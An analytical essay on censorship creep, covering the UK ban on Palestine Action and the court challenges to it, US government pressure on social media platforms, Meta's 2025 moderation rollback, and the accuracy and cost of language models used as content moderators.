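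Officials began considering a ban in February 2025. In March they advised that they knew of no precedent for banning an organisation over serious damage to property. The home secretary, Yvette Cooper, accepted the recommendation by mid-May, then paused for more information. On 20 June activists broke into the air force base at Brize Norton and sprayed paint into the engines of two aircraft. Cooper confirmed her decision the same day and announced it on 23 June. The Commons approved the ban on 2 July and the Lords the next day, and it took effect on 5 July. The same order banned two white supremacist groups, so MPs could not vote against one ban without voting against all three.

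The government argued that the group's campaign was escalating. It counted 158 actions after August 2024, of which 28 had caused significant damage. The attack in Bristol had involved violence against security guards and police. In 2023 the group had published a manual for supporters on how to form secret cells, use sledgehammers and avoid detection. Counter-terrorism police said that charging individuals did not deal with the network's leaders, recruitment or funding.

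From the beginning, the government intended the ban partly to limit the group's online speech. Officials advised that a ban would help stop the group from using media platforms to "project legitimacy and potentially radicalise people". Cooper told Parliament that the group's online presence had enabled it to recruit, train and raise money.

Ammori's lawyers replied that fewer than 1% of the actions met the definition of terrorism, that ordinary criminal law covered the damage, and that Britain has a long tradition of tolerating people who break the law to protest against injustice. They also pointed out that ministers had not banned an animal rights group whose campaign had caused about £1 million of damage. The Court of Appeal answered that nobody had assessed such groups as being concerned in terrorism. This reply is slightly circular, because the home secretary chooses which organisations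 her officials assess.

The two tests for creep give a mixed result. Parliament included serious damage to property in the definition in 2000, so the Act's wording covers the case, but no government is known to have used it this way in the next 25 years. Cooper announced and defended the ban in public, but it became law 12 days after her announcement, and the group had no chance to answer beforehand.

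### Can the usefulness of a ban justify it?

On 13 February 2026 three High Court judges ruled that the ban was unlawful. Part of their reasoning bears directly on censorship creep. Officials had told Cooper that a ban would give the police "additional levers". The judges held that her own published policy did not allow her to count this as a reason for the ban, because the same advantages would apply to any organisation she could ban.

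The judges also found the ban disproportionate because Palestine Action's terrorist acts had not yet reached the "level, scale and persistence" that would justify making its peaceful supporters criminals. They did not accept Ammori's account of the group as non-violent.

Five Court of Appeal judges reversed the decision on 15 June. They held that Cooper's policy did not limit what she could consider, and that judging whether a restriction is proportionate requires asking whether it will work. They also said the benefits of a ban vary, since banning a group whose members nearly all live abroad would achieve little. This is a good answer to the High Court's claim that the benefits are always the same. The reasoning is less reassuring when applied to a domestic protest movement, because the police can reach its members and its online following makes a ban more useful.

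The appeal judges gave the home secretary wide latitude because the case concerned national security, though they accepted that her decision "may have been borderline". They rejected her argument that supporters of Palestine Action had no free speech rights to weigh. Green objected in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law* that the ruling gives ministers broad powers under an already broad law.

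### Arrests

Officials had predicted that the severe penalties would "deter rather than embolden individuals". Thousands of people then held up signs reading "I oppose genocide, I support Palestine Action", many of them to get arrested. The police had arrested more than 2,000 by October 2025. The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court heard in November 2026 that there had been more than 3,000 arrests. Al-Monitor's *Fight over pro-Palestinian group ban heads to UK's highest court* (2026) reports that the campaign group Defend Our Juries puts the total at around 4,200, including more than 300 in London on Saturday 31 October. In June more than 700 cases were waiting in the courts of England and Wales.

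The Court of Appeal gave these arrests little weight as evidence of harm to free speech, because people holding such signs knew or should have known what they were doing. It was more concerned about people who support the Palestinian cause but stay silent for fear of breaking the law. It thought this group was probably large.

Their fear had some basis. In July 2025 police in Kent threatened a woman with arrest over a Palestinian flag and a sign saying "Free Gaza", and police in Leeds arrested a man whose placard reproduced a joke about the ban from the magazine *Private Eye*. Neither had expressed support for Palestine Action. If police officers mistake support for Palestinians for support for Palestine Action, moderators and classifiers are likely to make the same mistake.

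### Predicted and documented removals

A month after the ban, human rights groups wrote to ask Ofcom, Meta, Alphabet, X and TikTok's owner ByteDance how they would avoid removing lawful posts (Open Rights Group, *Implementation of Palestine Action proscription on social media*, 2025). The groups predicted that more posts would be removed, that algorithms would hide expressions of solidarity, and that people who reported on events would face trouble. An Ofcom spokesperson replied that the regulator had already given platforms detailed guidance (Arab News, *Pro-Palestine online content in UK risks censorship, rights groups warn*). The campaigners also met Ofcom, and said afterwards that they had learned little about how platforms would protect legal content.

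In February 2026, Open Rights Group's *High Court ruling on Palestine Action ban and online censorship* (2026), a second letter to Ofcom, alleged that removals had risen on Instagram, TikTok and X, as predicted. It gave no examples or numbers. Some of the removed posts may have supported the banned group, and the law requires companies to remove such posts. The letter is therefore weak evidence that platforms removed lawful support for Palestinians or reporting about the ban, much weaker than the 1,050 cases that Human Rights Watch checked after October 2023.

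Wrongful removals may still be common without being reported. Someone who complains in public that a platform removed their post about Palestine Action has to describe the post, and may worry that doing so would commit the offence again. Platforms can also show a post to fewer people without telling its author, and when people decide not to post at all, there is no removal to count. Ofcom could resolve much of this uncertainty by asking the companies how many posts they removed because of the ban and having an independent reviewer check a sample.

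One removal of a British journalist's accounts is better documented, but it followed an American designation rather than the British ban. *LinkedIn, Facebook and Instagram remove US designated Zaher Birawi*, by the campaign group UK Lawyers for Israel, reports that the three platforms acted after the group intervened.

### What independent courts changed

Ammori's case would have been impossible in Moscow. She obtained the government's internal advice, including the admission that the ban had no known precedent. The government lost the first round and had to defend its evidence again in the next two, although the judges heard some of it in private. The British ban names one organisation, and people may still march for Palestinians or demonstrate against Elbit. Russia's ban on the "LGBT movement" allows no such protest because it covers a way of life, and there is no organisation that could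 appeal.

The British courts have given online speech less protection while the case continues. After ruling against the ban, the High Court suspended its order so that the government could appeal. For the four months until the Court of Appeal ruled, supporting Palestine Action remained a crime, and platforms had to keep treating posts that did so as illegal under a ban that three judges had found unlawful. Ofcom was asked in the February letter whether it expected companies to go on removing posts during the appeal, whether they would have to restore them if the government lost, and whether the removals should apply to users elsewhere in Europe. The Online Safety Act lets users complain about wrongful removals, but it has no rule for posts removed under a ban that a court later overturns.

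The Supreme Court agreed in July to hear Ammori's appeal (The Jewish Chronicle, *Palestine Action founder allowed to appeal proscription in Supreme Court*, 2026) and heard it on 4 and 5 November. Her barrister argued that the group's aims were consistent with liberal democratic values. The Home Office replied that serious damage to property can be terrorism even if nobody intends to endanger life. Two Jewish organisations said that activists had attacked Jewish charities and businesses and that lifting the ban would revive a dangerous movement. Another Jewish group called the claim that Palestine Action targets Jews a "fundamental fallacy".

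The justices reserved judgment. If Ammori wins, Palestine Action will come off the list and posts supporting it will no longer be terrorism content. The definition that ministers used will stay in the Act, because she has never disputed in her case that the group met it.

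## The United States: government pressure on platforms in both directions

The First Amendment protects most praise of violent groups, so an American government could not copy Britain's ban on expressing support for Palestine Action. It can still ask companies to remove lawful posts, and over the past decade officials have done so on a widening range of subjects. Officials have also pressed companies to remove less. In January 2025 Meta scaled back much of its automated removal, which makes the United States a good place to test whether an expansion of content removal can be reversed.

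### From Islamic State to the pandemic

In January 2016 the White House chief of staff, the attorney general and the director of the FBI met technology executives in California to discuss Islamic State's use of their services. After Russia interfered in that year's election, discussions turned to foreign influence, and the FBI set up a task force that told platforms about suspicious accounts. Advisers openly borrowed from counter-terrorism during this period. Alex Stamos, for example, urged Congress to build on the example of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT).

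Officials then turned to Americans' own speech. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) forwarded complaints from state and local officials about false posts on voting. Mayer Brown's *US Supreme Court Decision Alert* (2024) describes federal officials urging companies not to spread misinformation about COVID-19 or the 2020 and 2022 elections. In February 2022 the Department of Homeland Security's terrorism bulletin listed false claims about COVID-19 and elections among the causes of a heightened threat.

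That bulletin applied counter-terrorism reasoning to ordinary political speech. But platforms had been removing such claims for nearly two years by then, and health officials mostly argued from public health. The counter-terrorism model probably shaped the work on foreign influence more. Some of the pressure came from inside the companies. In Tech Policy Press' *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes That Transcend Politics*, someone who joined Meta's content policy team in 2019 recalls "internal and external forces" using the pandemic, the unrest after George Floyd's death and the 2020 election to push for more restrictions.

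The campaign group Free Press makes a good case for some of this contact. It argues that officials should give platforms factual information about foreign interference and incitement to violence, which a company may have no other way of learning. However, a warning about foreign hackers can lead platforms to remove journalism. In *Zuckerberg Declares War on Censorship (Not Really Though)*, the reporter Ken Klippenstein says Meta blocked links to his article containing a hacked dossier on Senator Marco Rubio after the FBI notified the company.

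### *Murthy v. Missouri* and *NRA v. Vullo*

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued the Biden administration over these contacts. On 4 July 2023 Judge Terry Doughty, in Louisiana, ordered many officials to stop urging platforms to remove protected speech. The Fifth Circuit appeals court narrowed his order but agreed that the White House, the Surgeon General's office, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the FBI and CISA had probably acted unlawfully, either by coercing the platforms or by encouraging them so heavily that the removals became the government's own acts.

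The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three on 26 June 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*, without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Because they wanted an order restricting the officials' future conduct, they also had to show that the harm was likely to happen again. Justice Amy Coney Barrett required them to link pressure from a specific agency on a specific platform to the removal of a specific person's posts. They could not, partly because platforms had long "targeted speech they judge to be false or misleading" for their own reasons. The officials' contacts with platforms had also become much less frequent by 2022.

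The three dissenting justices thought the pressure on Facebook was "blatantly unconstitutional", a phrase the Louisiana Attorney General has since quoted. The majority did not decide when persuasion becomes coercion in such dealings. The people whose posts were removed needed evidence that only the government and the platforms had, as in the Israeli case over the Cyber Unit.

A month before *Murthy*, all nine justices agreed in *NRA v. Vullo* that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them. Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance in New York, had allegedly offered to overlook an insurer's other breaches if it stopped doing business with the National Rifle Association. Under *Vullo*, a threat need not be explicit. Judges consider the official's wording and powers, whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing, and how the company understood the message.

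*Vullo* gives speakers a strong right, but most of them cannot enforce it after *Murthy*. Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, concluded that in practice only the platforms might be able to challenge government pressure. However, a platform that has just agreed to an official's request has little reason to sue.

### The government settles with its critics

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order called "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship". In it, he accused the Biden administration of coercing platforms and told officials not to abridge citizens' speech unconstitutionally. The Missouri litigation was still in the lower courts, so the government was now defending conduct he had condemned.

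*Missouri v. Biden* settled on 23 March 2026. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA may not threaten five named platforms with punishment to make them remove protected speech, and may not direct or veto their moderation decisions. Officials may still give companies information or say publicly that a post is wrong. The encyclopedia calls the ban permanent, but Particle.news' *Federal Consent Decree Bars Three Agencies From Coercing Major Platforms* reports a ten-year term. Particle.news also reports that the decree protects only the individual plaintiffs' accounts and official posts by representatives of the two plaintiff states.

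A White House spokesman told The Daily Signal that the previous government's pressure campaign was "one of the most egregious acts of corruption" of the Biden years. In May 2026, *Justice Department Settles Lawsuit Challenging Biden Administration's Alleged Social Media* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) announced another settlement, with the writer Alex Berenson. The administration gave up little in these agreements. They restrict agencies that had pressed companies about health and elections, but the March decree does not bind the White House, the FBI or the Justice Department. By then, the Justice Department had been making demands of its own.

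### Meta cuts back

On 7 January 2025 Meta said it had been removing too much content. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and limited much of its automated scanning to illegal and severe material, including terrorism, child abuse, drugs and fraud. For lesser violations, it would generally wait for someone to report a post before acting. It also switched off systems that made too many mistakes and raised the confidence threshold at which others removed content.

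So Meta kept the oldest use of its tools and gave up some of the later ones, which is the opposite of censorship creep. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that many people saw the decision as an attempt to appease Trump. According to the Tech Policy Press article, politics was only part of the reason, and the article points to a speech Mark Zuckerberg gave in 2019 in favour of free expression. Both can be true, but Zuckerberg held those views throughout the years when Meta's rules were growing stricter, so the timing suggests that the change of government mattered more.

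The table compares Facebook before and after the change. The first four rows use Meta's data, some of it reported in Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). Prevalence is the estimated share of all views that went to rule-breaking material. The last two rows come from a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group, which examined comments aimed at 100 members of Congress. The figures in those rows are from Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026).

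| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spam removed per quarter | 730 million | 366 million |
| Fake accounts removed per quarter | 1.4 billion | 1 billion |
| Prevalence of bullying and harassment | 0.06–0.07% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Prevalence of violent and graphic content | 0.06–0.07% | about 0.09% |
| Abusive comments in six months | 24,000 | 78,000 |
| Violent threats in six months | 1,800 | 7,600 |

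Facebook acted on only 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, its lowest figure since 2018. Meta clearly removed less, but it is harder to tell how much lawful speech stayed up as a result. It estimated that one or two in ten of its removals in December 2024 had been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by half, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a fall of more than 75%.

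As SMEX pointed out, a company that removes fewer posts will make fewer mistakes even if its judgement is no better. The share of removals that are wrong is a better measure of accuracy. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put that share at about one in ten globally, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at around 9% on Facebook and 8% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. These figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier estimate, but they suggest that most of the American improvement came from removing less.

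The harm caused by that restraint is also uncertain. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook reached 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, about three times the level before the change. Meta attributes the latest increase to real events, and a change in how reviewers labelled samples accounted for much of an earlier one. In June 2026 Meta replied to CCDH that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not risen during 2025. But Meta measures violations of its current rules, so insults it now permits no longer count.

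CCDH's numbers are alarming, especially those for threats, which Meta's rules still forbid. They come from an AI classifier, according to Particle.news' *Meta Moderation Rollback Linked to Surge in Threats Against US Lawmakers*, and they compare the months before and after a presidential inauguration. Politicians may have attracted more anger after the inauguration regardless of what Meta did. Without a similar count from a platform that had not changed its rules, the study can't show how much of the increase Meta's changes caused.

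Meta meanwhile did more under its policy on dangerous organisations. The US government designated several drug cartels as foreign terrorist organisations in February 2025, and by August Meta had a dedicated team looking for accounts used to smuggle people, weapons or drugs across the Mexican border. Meta's list already included drug traffickers, so this was more an increase in enforcement than an extension to a new subject. Outsiders can't measure the increase, because the public figures in Meta's *Dangerous Organizations* leave out criminal groups.

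### The apps that tracked immigration agents

The Trump administration condemned its predecessor's pressure on platforms while applying its own to protect Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers. ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let people report sightings of these officers. In June 2025, senior officials began threatening to investigate and prosecute its developer, Joshua Aaron, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represents him. On 2 October Apple removed ICEBlock and similar apps, and Attorney General Pam Bondi told Fox News that her department had contacted Apple "demanding" ICEBlock's removal.

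One of the other apps was Eyes Up, which people used to post videos of immigration operations. Apple had approved it in August, but cited information from law enforcement and a rule against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content" when it removed the app. AppleInsider's *ICE monitoring app takedowns violated the First Amendment* reports that Facebook disabled a group called "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland" on 14 October. Bondi and the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, both took credit.

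The officials said they were stopping people from "doxing" agents, or exposing their personal details so that others could harm them. The danger to agents was real, as a gunman's attack on an ICE facility in Dallas on 24 September had shown. But people also used these tools to avoid agents or record them in public, which the First Amendment generally protects.

Kassandra Rosado, the Facebook group's founder, and the makers of Eyes Up sued, and on 17 April 2026 Judge Jorge Alonso ruled that they would probably win. Goldman (2026), in *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives*, explains that *Murthy* did not block their case because the companies had already reviewed the material and left it up, they removed it immediately after officials contacted them, and the officials boasted about the removals. Relying on *Vullo*, Alonso treated statements about prosecuting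 people who exposed agents as thinly veiled threats to the companies.

Particle.news' *Federal Judge Blocks Government Pressure on Apple and Facebook* reports that the judge's injunction bars the two departments from pressing the companies to remove such content. It can't make Apple or Facebook restore anything. When he issued it, the app and the group had been unavailable for six months, and in that time the government had carried out many of the operations people wanted to record.

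In Aaron's separate case, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) drew on *Murthy* to argue that Apple might have removed ICEBlock because of its own "independent incentives to moderate content". The Biden administration had defended itself in much the same way. Goldman, a law professor and fierce critic of Trump, asks what would have happened if Bondi and Noem had just thanked the companies. The plaintiffs would have found it far harder to prove coercion. *Rosado* therefore does limit official pressure, but mainly when officials talk openly about applying it.

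Counter-terrorism tools played little part in these removals. Apple can delete any app from its store without a hash list or a classifier, and no official is known to have cited success against Islamic State to justify them. The removals were easy because Apple controls the only ordinary way to install apps on an iPhone and had a rule vague enough to cover these apps.

### The domestic terrorism memorandum

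Trump did openly adapt counter-terrorism institutions in another document. On 25 September 2025, two weeks after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, he signed *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (The White House, 2025), known as NSPM-7. In it, he orders the Joint Terrorism Task Forces, which bring together the FBI and local police, to investigate political violence and the people who fund or organise it. He cites two attempts on his life, the Dallas shooting and a rise of more than 1,000% in attacks on ICE officers.

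The memorandum does not order platforms to remove posts, but it covers much more than murder plots. Its priorities for domestic terrorism include trespass, "civil disorder" and organised doxing. It lists anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and hostility to traditional views on the family among the "common threads" of the violence. Investigators who use that list as a guide will spend much of their time reading lawful opinions.

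The memorandum defines doxing as exposing private information, such as a home address, with the explicit intent of encouraging harassment or violence. Reporting that agents are on a particular street would not normally meet that definition, but a week later officials were using the word for apps that did little more than report such sightings.

Lawyers at DLA Piper (2025) note that the memorandum gives agencies no new powers, but they read it as a sign that the government will apply old laws aggressively to new targets. Curtis (2025) makes the same point in her title, *Turning Powerful Post 9-11 Counterterrorism Tools Onto Domestic Policy Targets*. Klippenstein, quoted by Common Dreams, argues that using an existing network lets the White House avoid scrutiny by Congress. A president who wanted a new agency to investigate domestic movements would have had to ask for money and legislation.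 ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) describes charities and campaigners as the real targets.

The effect on platforms is likely to come through terrorist designations. On 22 September Trump declared Antifa, a loose movement of anti-fascist activists, a domestic terrorist organisation. American law has no formal list of domestic terrorist groups comparable to its list of foreign ones, so the declaration did not oblige companies to do anything. In March 2026, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company would remove posts about Antifa or QAnon if they also contained "content-level threat signals".

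The Intercept obtained the rule's internal wording for its article *Facebook and Instagram Tighten Censorship Rules for Saying "Antifa"* (2026). The signals include bringing a weapon to an event, but also "military language", references to vandalism and mentions of historical violence. A post comparing modern activists with soldiers in the Second World War could qualify. Meta did not answer when the reporter asked whether it had discussed the rule with the administration.

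It isn't clear that the new rule is stricter overall. Meta had restricted both movements, one on the left and one on the right, since 2020, and it treats them alike. The rule also requires a sign of violence, as the Oversight Board did when it narrowed the ban on "shaheed". But Meta's signs are much broader than the Board's, and Meta did not publish them, so users can't know which posts the rule covers.

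### Searching visa holders' posts

A government can also act against a speaker without asking a platform to remove anything. In March 2025 the State Department began using AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas and other designated groups. Axios, which first reported the programme, said officials called it "Catch and Revoke". That June the department told student visa applicants to make their profiles public.

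The administration argues that a visa is a privilege and that immigration law already excludes foreigners who endorse terrorism. Critics reply that the administration has treated criticism of Israel as support for Hamas. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston, William Young, ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. Trump's order against federal censorship gave the students and academics little protection, because its promise not to abridge speech referred to American citizens.

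Nobody has published an error rate for the software. Meta's systems, which perform a similar task, have removed neutral mentions of Hamas. A mistake by this software could lead to someone losing their place at university rather than a post. Students who know about the searches may also delete old posts or write nothing, and neither would appear in any platform's removal figures.

### What remains after a retreat

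Content moderation has clearly contracted as well as expanded. CISA stopped forwarding election complaints in 2022, before any court ordered it to, and Meta gave up far more removals than the government has demanded since. In *On "Censorship"*, Zick condemns coercion by either party but considers Trump's campaign uniquely dangerous because it reaches universities, law firms and broadcasters as well as platforms.

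Some states have tried to force platforms to carry more speech. *First Amendment Inversion*, an article in the Texas Law Review, describes a 2021 Texas law that forbade large platforms to "censor" users for their viewpoints. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts but indicated that a platform's choices about its main feeds are protected speech. Conservatives had borrowed the left's arguments about private power, while liberals defended big companies' rights. The article predicts that such reversals will recur because each side's political aims only sometimes fit free-speech doctrine.

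Meta could reverse its retreat fairly easily. A confidence threshold is a setting, and Meta said it would switch off its less accurate systems while it improved them. In the worked example based on Volokh's argument, the tool that cost 100 still exists, and its second use will resume once that use is worth more than 5. Other parts of the capacity are shrinking. Just Security's *What Online Platforms Can and Must Do* describes large cuts to safety teams, and restoring experienced staff is harder than changing a setting. The American fact-checkers are also gone, although Meta still pays for fact-checking abroad.

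Demands for a return to stricter moderation have already begun. After CCDH's study, the Republican senator John Curtis blamed reduced oversight for the rise in abuse. In August 2026 a letter published by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2026), a Democrat, pressed Meta over its cuts before the midterm elections. Members of Congress may reasonably worry about death threats, and a company could search for those without reviving its old rules on misinformation. Whether the company would stop there depends on who is making the demands, and neither *Murthy* nor the March settlement gives most users a way to find out.

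## Moderation by language models

Meta can switch its old classifiers back on, but to remove a new kind of post it would need newly labelled examples and more training. A language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, needs neither, because it can apply a policy that the operator writes in ordinary language to each post. Hash matching still finds copies of a known file with the least computation, but a language model can look for a subject or an opinion even if nobody has collected examples of it.

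Language models that can follow a written policy weaken one obstacle in the worked example based on Volokh's argument, where an operator turned down a second use worth 30 because a new classifier would have cost 40. If writing a policy costs only 10, the operator goes ahead. How far real costs have fallen depends on how well the models follow such policies and how much it costs to run them on every post.

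### YouTube's classifiers and the Syrian war

Even the older technology could remove a lot of lawful material while still targeting only extremist content. In June 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos, and by August this had doubled the rate at which it removed them, according to ITPro's *YouTube wrongly removes Syria conflict videos* (2017). But the site also held many videos relating to Syria. The Benton Institute's *Erasing History* puts the number at about 4 million. Activists had uploaded many of them as evidence of atrocities, and YouTube removed thousands that summer.

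The best count came from the Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of crimes by all sides in the war. According to The New Arab, its co-founder Hadi al-Khatib reviewed about 900 groups and individuals and said YouTube had closed some 180 channels since June. His group had recovered about 20 of the channels, with some 400,000 videos, and was waiting for a decision on another 150,000 videos. The Benton Institute reported that 900 channels disappeared within a few days, but it may have confused the number he reviewed with the number YouTube closed.

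By 2021 the Archive had helped restore more than 650,000 videos, only a fraction of those deleted, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. The accounts that YouTube deleted and later restored included that of Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently, a group that documented Islamic State's abuses. The losses mattered to prosecutors as well as historians. In August 2017 the International Criminal Court relied heavily on social media video when it issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, Scripps News noted.

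Software and human reviewers both contributed to the mistaken removals. CNN's *YouTube and Syria* (2017) reports that YouTube admitted to "the wrong call" in some cases, and that people reviewed almost every flagged post before the company removed it. A clip of a militant firing a rocket can look the same whether a recruiter or a witness uploads it, and a reviewer with a long queue may not check who did. YouTube made more mistakes because it was enforcing an existing rule on many more videos. It had not added a new category of banned content, so this was not censorship creep.

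### A written policy instead of labelled examples

Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify call the newer method policy-as-prompt. Their paper, *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), explains that the guidelines annotators once used to label training examples can now go straight into the prompt, the text that instructs the model.

Leaving out the annotators saves money but removes a check. Palla and colleagues point out that annotators used to try a policy on awkward cases and report where it was unclear. Annotators could also expose misuse. A company that wanted a classifier for criticism of its owner would have had to explain the category to a group of annotators, any of whom could object or call a journalist, whereas a single employee can write a prompt that does the same job.

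In October 2025, OpenAI released two language models for content moderation, called gpt-oss-safeguard. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), each model takes a policy and a piece of content, then outputs its reasoning and a classification. The operator's software then deletes the post, sends it to a person or does nothing.

A platform with a policy against praise of Islamic State could extend it to Palestine Action by adding a name, or to insults against a minister by adding a paragraph. It would need no new examples. It would also need no help from OpenAI, because anyone can download the models and run them privately. OpenAI attaches a usage policy to the models but cannot monitor private copies. The uses OpenAI itself suggests are harmless, such as finding posts about cheating on a gaming forum or fake reviews on a review site.

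OpenAI first developed the method for its own products. Chatbot companies also have to deal with extremist material, which may be why Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025. OpenAI's internal version, Safety Reasoner, lets the company change a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. But it uses a lot of computing power, and in some recent launches this kind of checking took up as much as 16% of the total. OpenAI therefore often runs small trained classifiers first and passes only the content they flag to the larger model. An operator with that arrangement may still need a new first-stage classifier for an unfamiliar subject, so part of the old barrier to moderating new subjects remains.

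Staff at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network also known as RedNote, tried another way to avoid retraining. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, built a library of 40,000 posts that moderators had already judged. For each new post, their system finds the 16 most similar cases and decides the label by a vote among those that are similar enough. To change the policy, the company relabels old cases.

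The researchers tested the system on "male-female opposition", a category for posts that set men and women against each other, often through sarcasm or sweeping claims rather than open abuse. A revision involving exemptions to the rule changed the correct label for 10,000 of the 50,000 posts in the dataset. After the revision, the system's average precision, the share of its labels that were right, fell from 84.6% to 82.9%, while that of a conventionally trained model fell from 77.2% to 65.1%.

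The test used stored posts rather than the live service, so it is evidence only of capability. People were still involved, since 20 moderators supplied the labels. But the category is very different from terrorism, and it could easily include a woman's complaint about how men behave. A system that can adapt to a change in 20% of its labels without retraining could adapt just as easily to a politically motivated change.

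### Accuracy and cost

Three studies tested language models as moderators. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models and professional reviewers spotted subjects that advertisers may want to avoid, such as drugs and war, in 1,500 videos, using up to a minute of each. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested models, including Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, on hate speech. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and asked models to apply Bluesky's rules to them.

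The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall (the share of rule-breaking content that a system finds). A perfect score is 1. For the videos and the Bluesky posts, the cost per 1,000 items is calculated from the published total cost and the number of items.

| Material | Reviewer | F1 score | Cost per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos (Levi and colleagues) | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.91 | $18 |
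| | GPT-4o | 0.87 | $280 |
| | Professional reviewers | 0.98 | $649 |
| Short test sentences (Paschalides and colleagues) | Jev | 0.96 | $0.03 |
| | GPT-6 Sol | 0.98 | $1.18 |
| Random Bluesky posts, full rules (Majumdar and colleagues) | Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | about $12 |
| | GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | about $16 |

At these prices a large platform could afford to have a model read everything. Checking a billion short texts would cost about $33,000 with Jev and $1.2 million with GPT-6 Sol. Checking a billion Bluesky posts would cost much more, roughly $12 million with Gemini 3.5, because they can include pictures and the model has to read a rulebook of about 3,000 words each time. Specifying a new target now costs very little, but the operator pays the full bill again if the model has to reread every post for each new policy.

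The F1 scores can't be compared between studies because some test sets contain far more rule-breaking material than a real platform does. Gemini 3.5 scored 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, but only 0.60 on randomly chosen ones. The professional reviewers in Levi's study beat every model, but those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have probably narrowed the gap.

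### Whether models follow the policy

A new policy that is easy to introduce is of limited use to an operator if the model doesn't apply it as written. Paschalides and colleagues tested models with and without each dataset's own definition of hate speech. Supplying the definition changed up to 28% of a model's decisions. It significantly improved agreement with the human labels in eight of 28 comparisons and significantly worsened it in another eight. An operator who rewrites a policy can therefore expect the model's decisions to change, but not necessarily in the way intended.

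Even small changes to a policy's formatting or wording can change a model's decisions. Palla and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 2,115 real requests for playlists, along with several versions of the same policy. The model was about 79% accurate with both a version that altered the punctuation and one that shortened the phrasing, but the two versions produced different answers to some of the same requests. A change in punctuation could therefore lead to a post being removed without affecting the company's accuracy figures. Switching to another model can also change the outcome, since models often disagree markedly about the same content, according to research cited in *xList-Hate* (2026).

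Some of this inconsistency comes from the rules themselves. Majumdar and colleagues had two members of their team independently judge which of two models had made the better decision on posts where the models disagreed. The two people agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, and more training would not settle that kind of disagreement.

Language models apply simple prohibitions more accurately than rules with exceptions. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, gave models conversations between users and chatbots and asked them to list every rule each conversation broke. When the rules were independent, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got the whole list right in 38.6% of cases. When the researchers added exceptions and conditions, the figure fell to 2.0%. GPT-5.5, a much more capable general model, fell from 54.0% to 35.3%.

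This is a far harder task than deciding whether to remove one post, since the average list contained about six broken rules. The smaller tool also did much better when the researchers asked about one rule at a time, getting 42.3% of the lists right even with exceptions. But most policies protect lawful speech through exceptions. The European law on terrorist content exempts journalism and research, and Meta lets users report on or condemn a banned group. A model that applies "remove praise of this group" well but "unless the post is reporting it" poorly will make the same kind of mistake as YouTube's classifiers did in 2017.

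*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that when OpenAI tested the two models with several policies at once, the larger one got every label right for 46.3% of inputs. OpenAI also warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. Operators who care about accuracy therefore have a reason to keep paying for labelled examples, though those who mainly want to get rid of a troublesome subject may not mind the errors.

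### Why most flags can be wrong

Extremist posts are a tiny share of what people upload, so even an accurate model can flag more posts wrongly than correctly. If 100,000 of a billion posts are extremist, a model that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 99,000 extremist posts and about a million others.

- It correctly flags 99% of 100,000 posts, which is 99,000.
- It wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,900,000 posts, which is 999,900.
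- The total is 1,098,900 flags, of which 99,000, or about 9%, are right.

The company could truthfully say that its system catches 99% of extremist posts, even though ten of every eleven posts it flags are not extremist. For half the flags to be correct, the company would have to cut the share of non-extremist posts that the system flags to about 0.01%.

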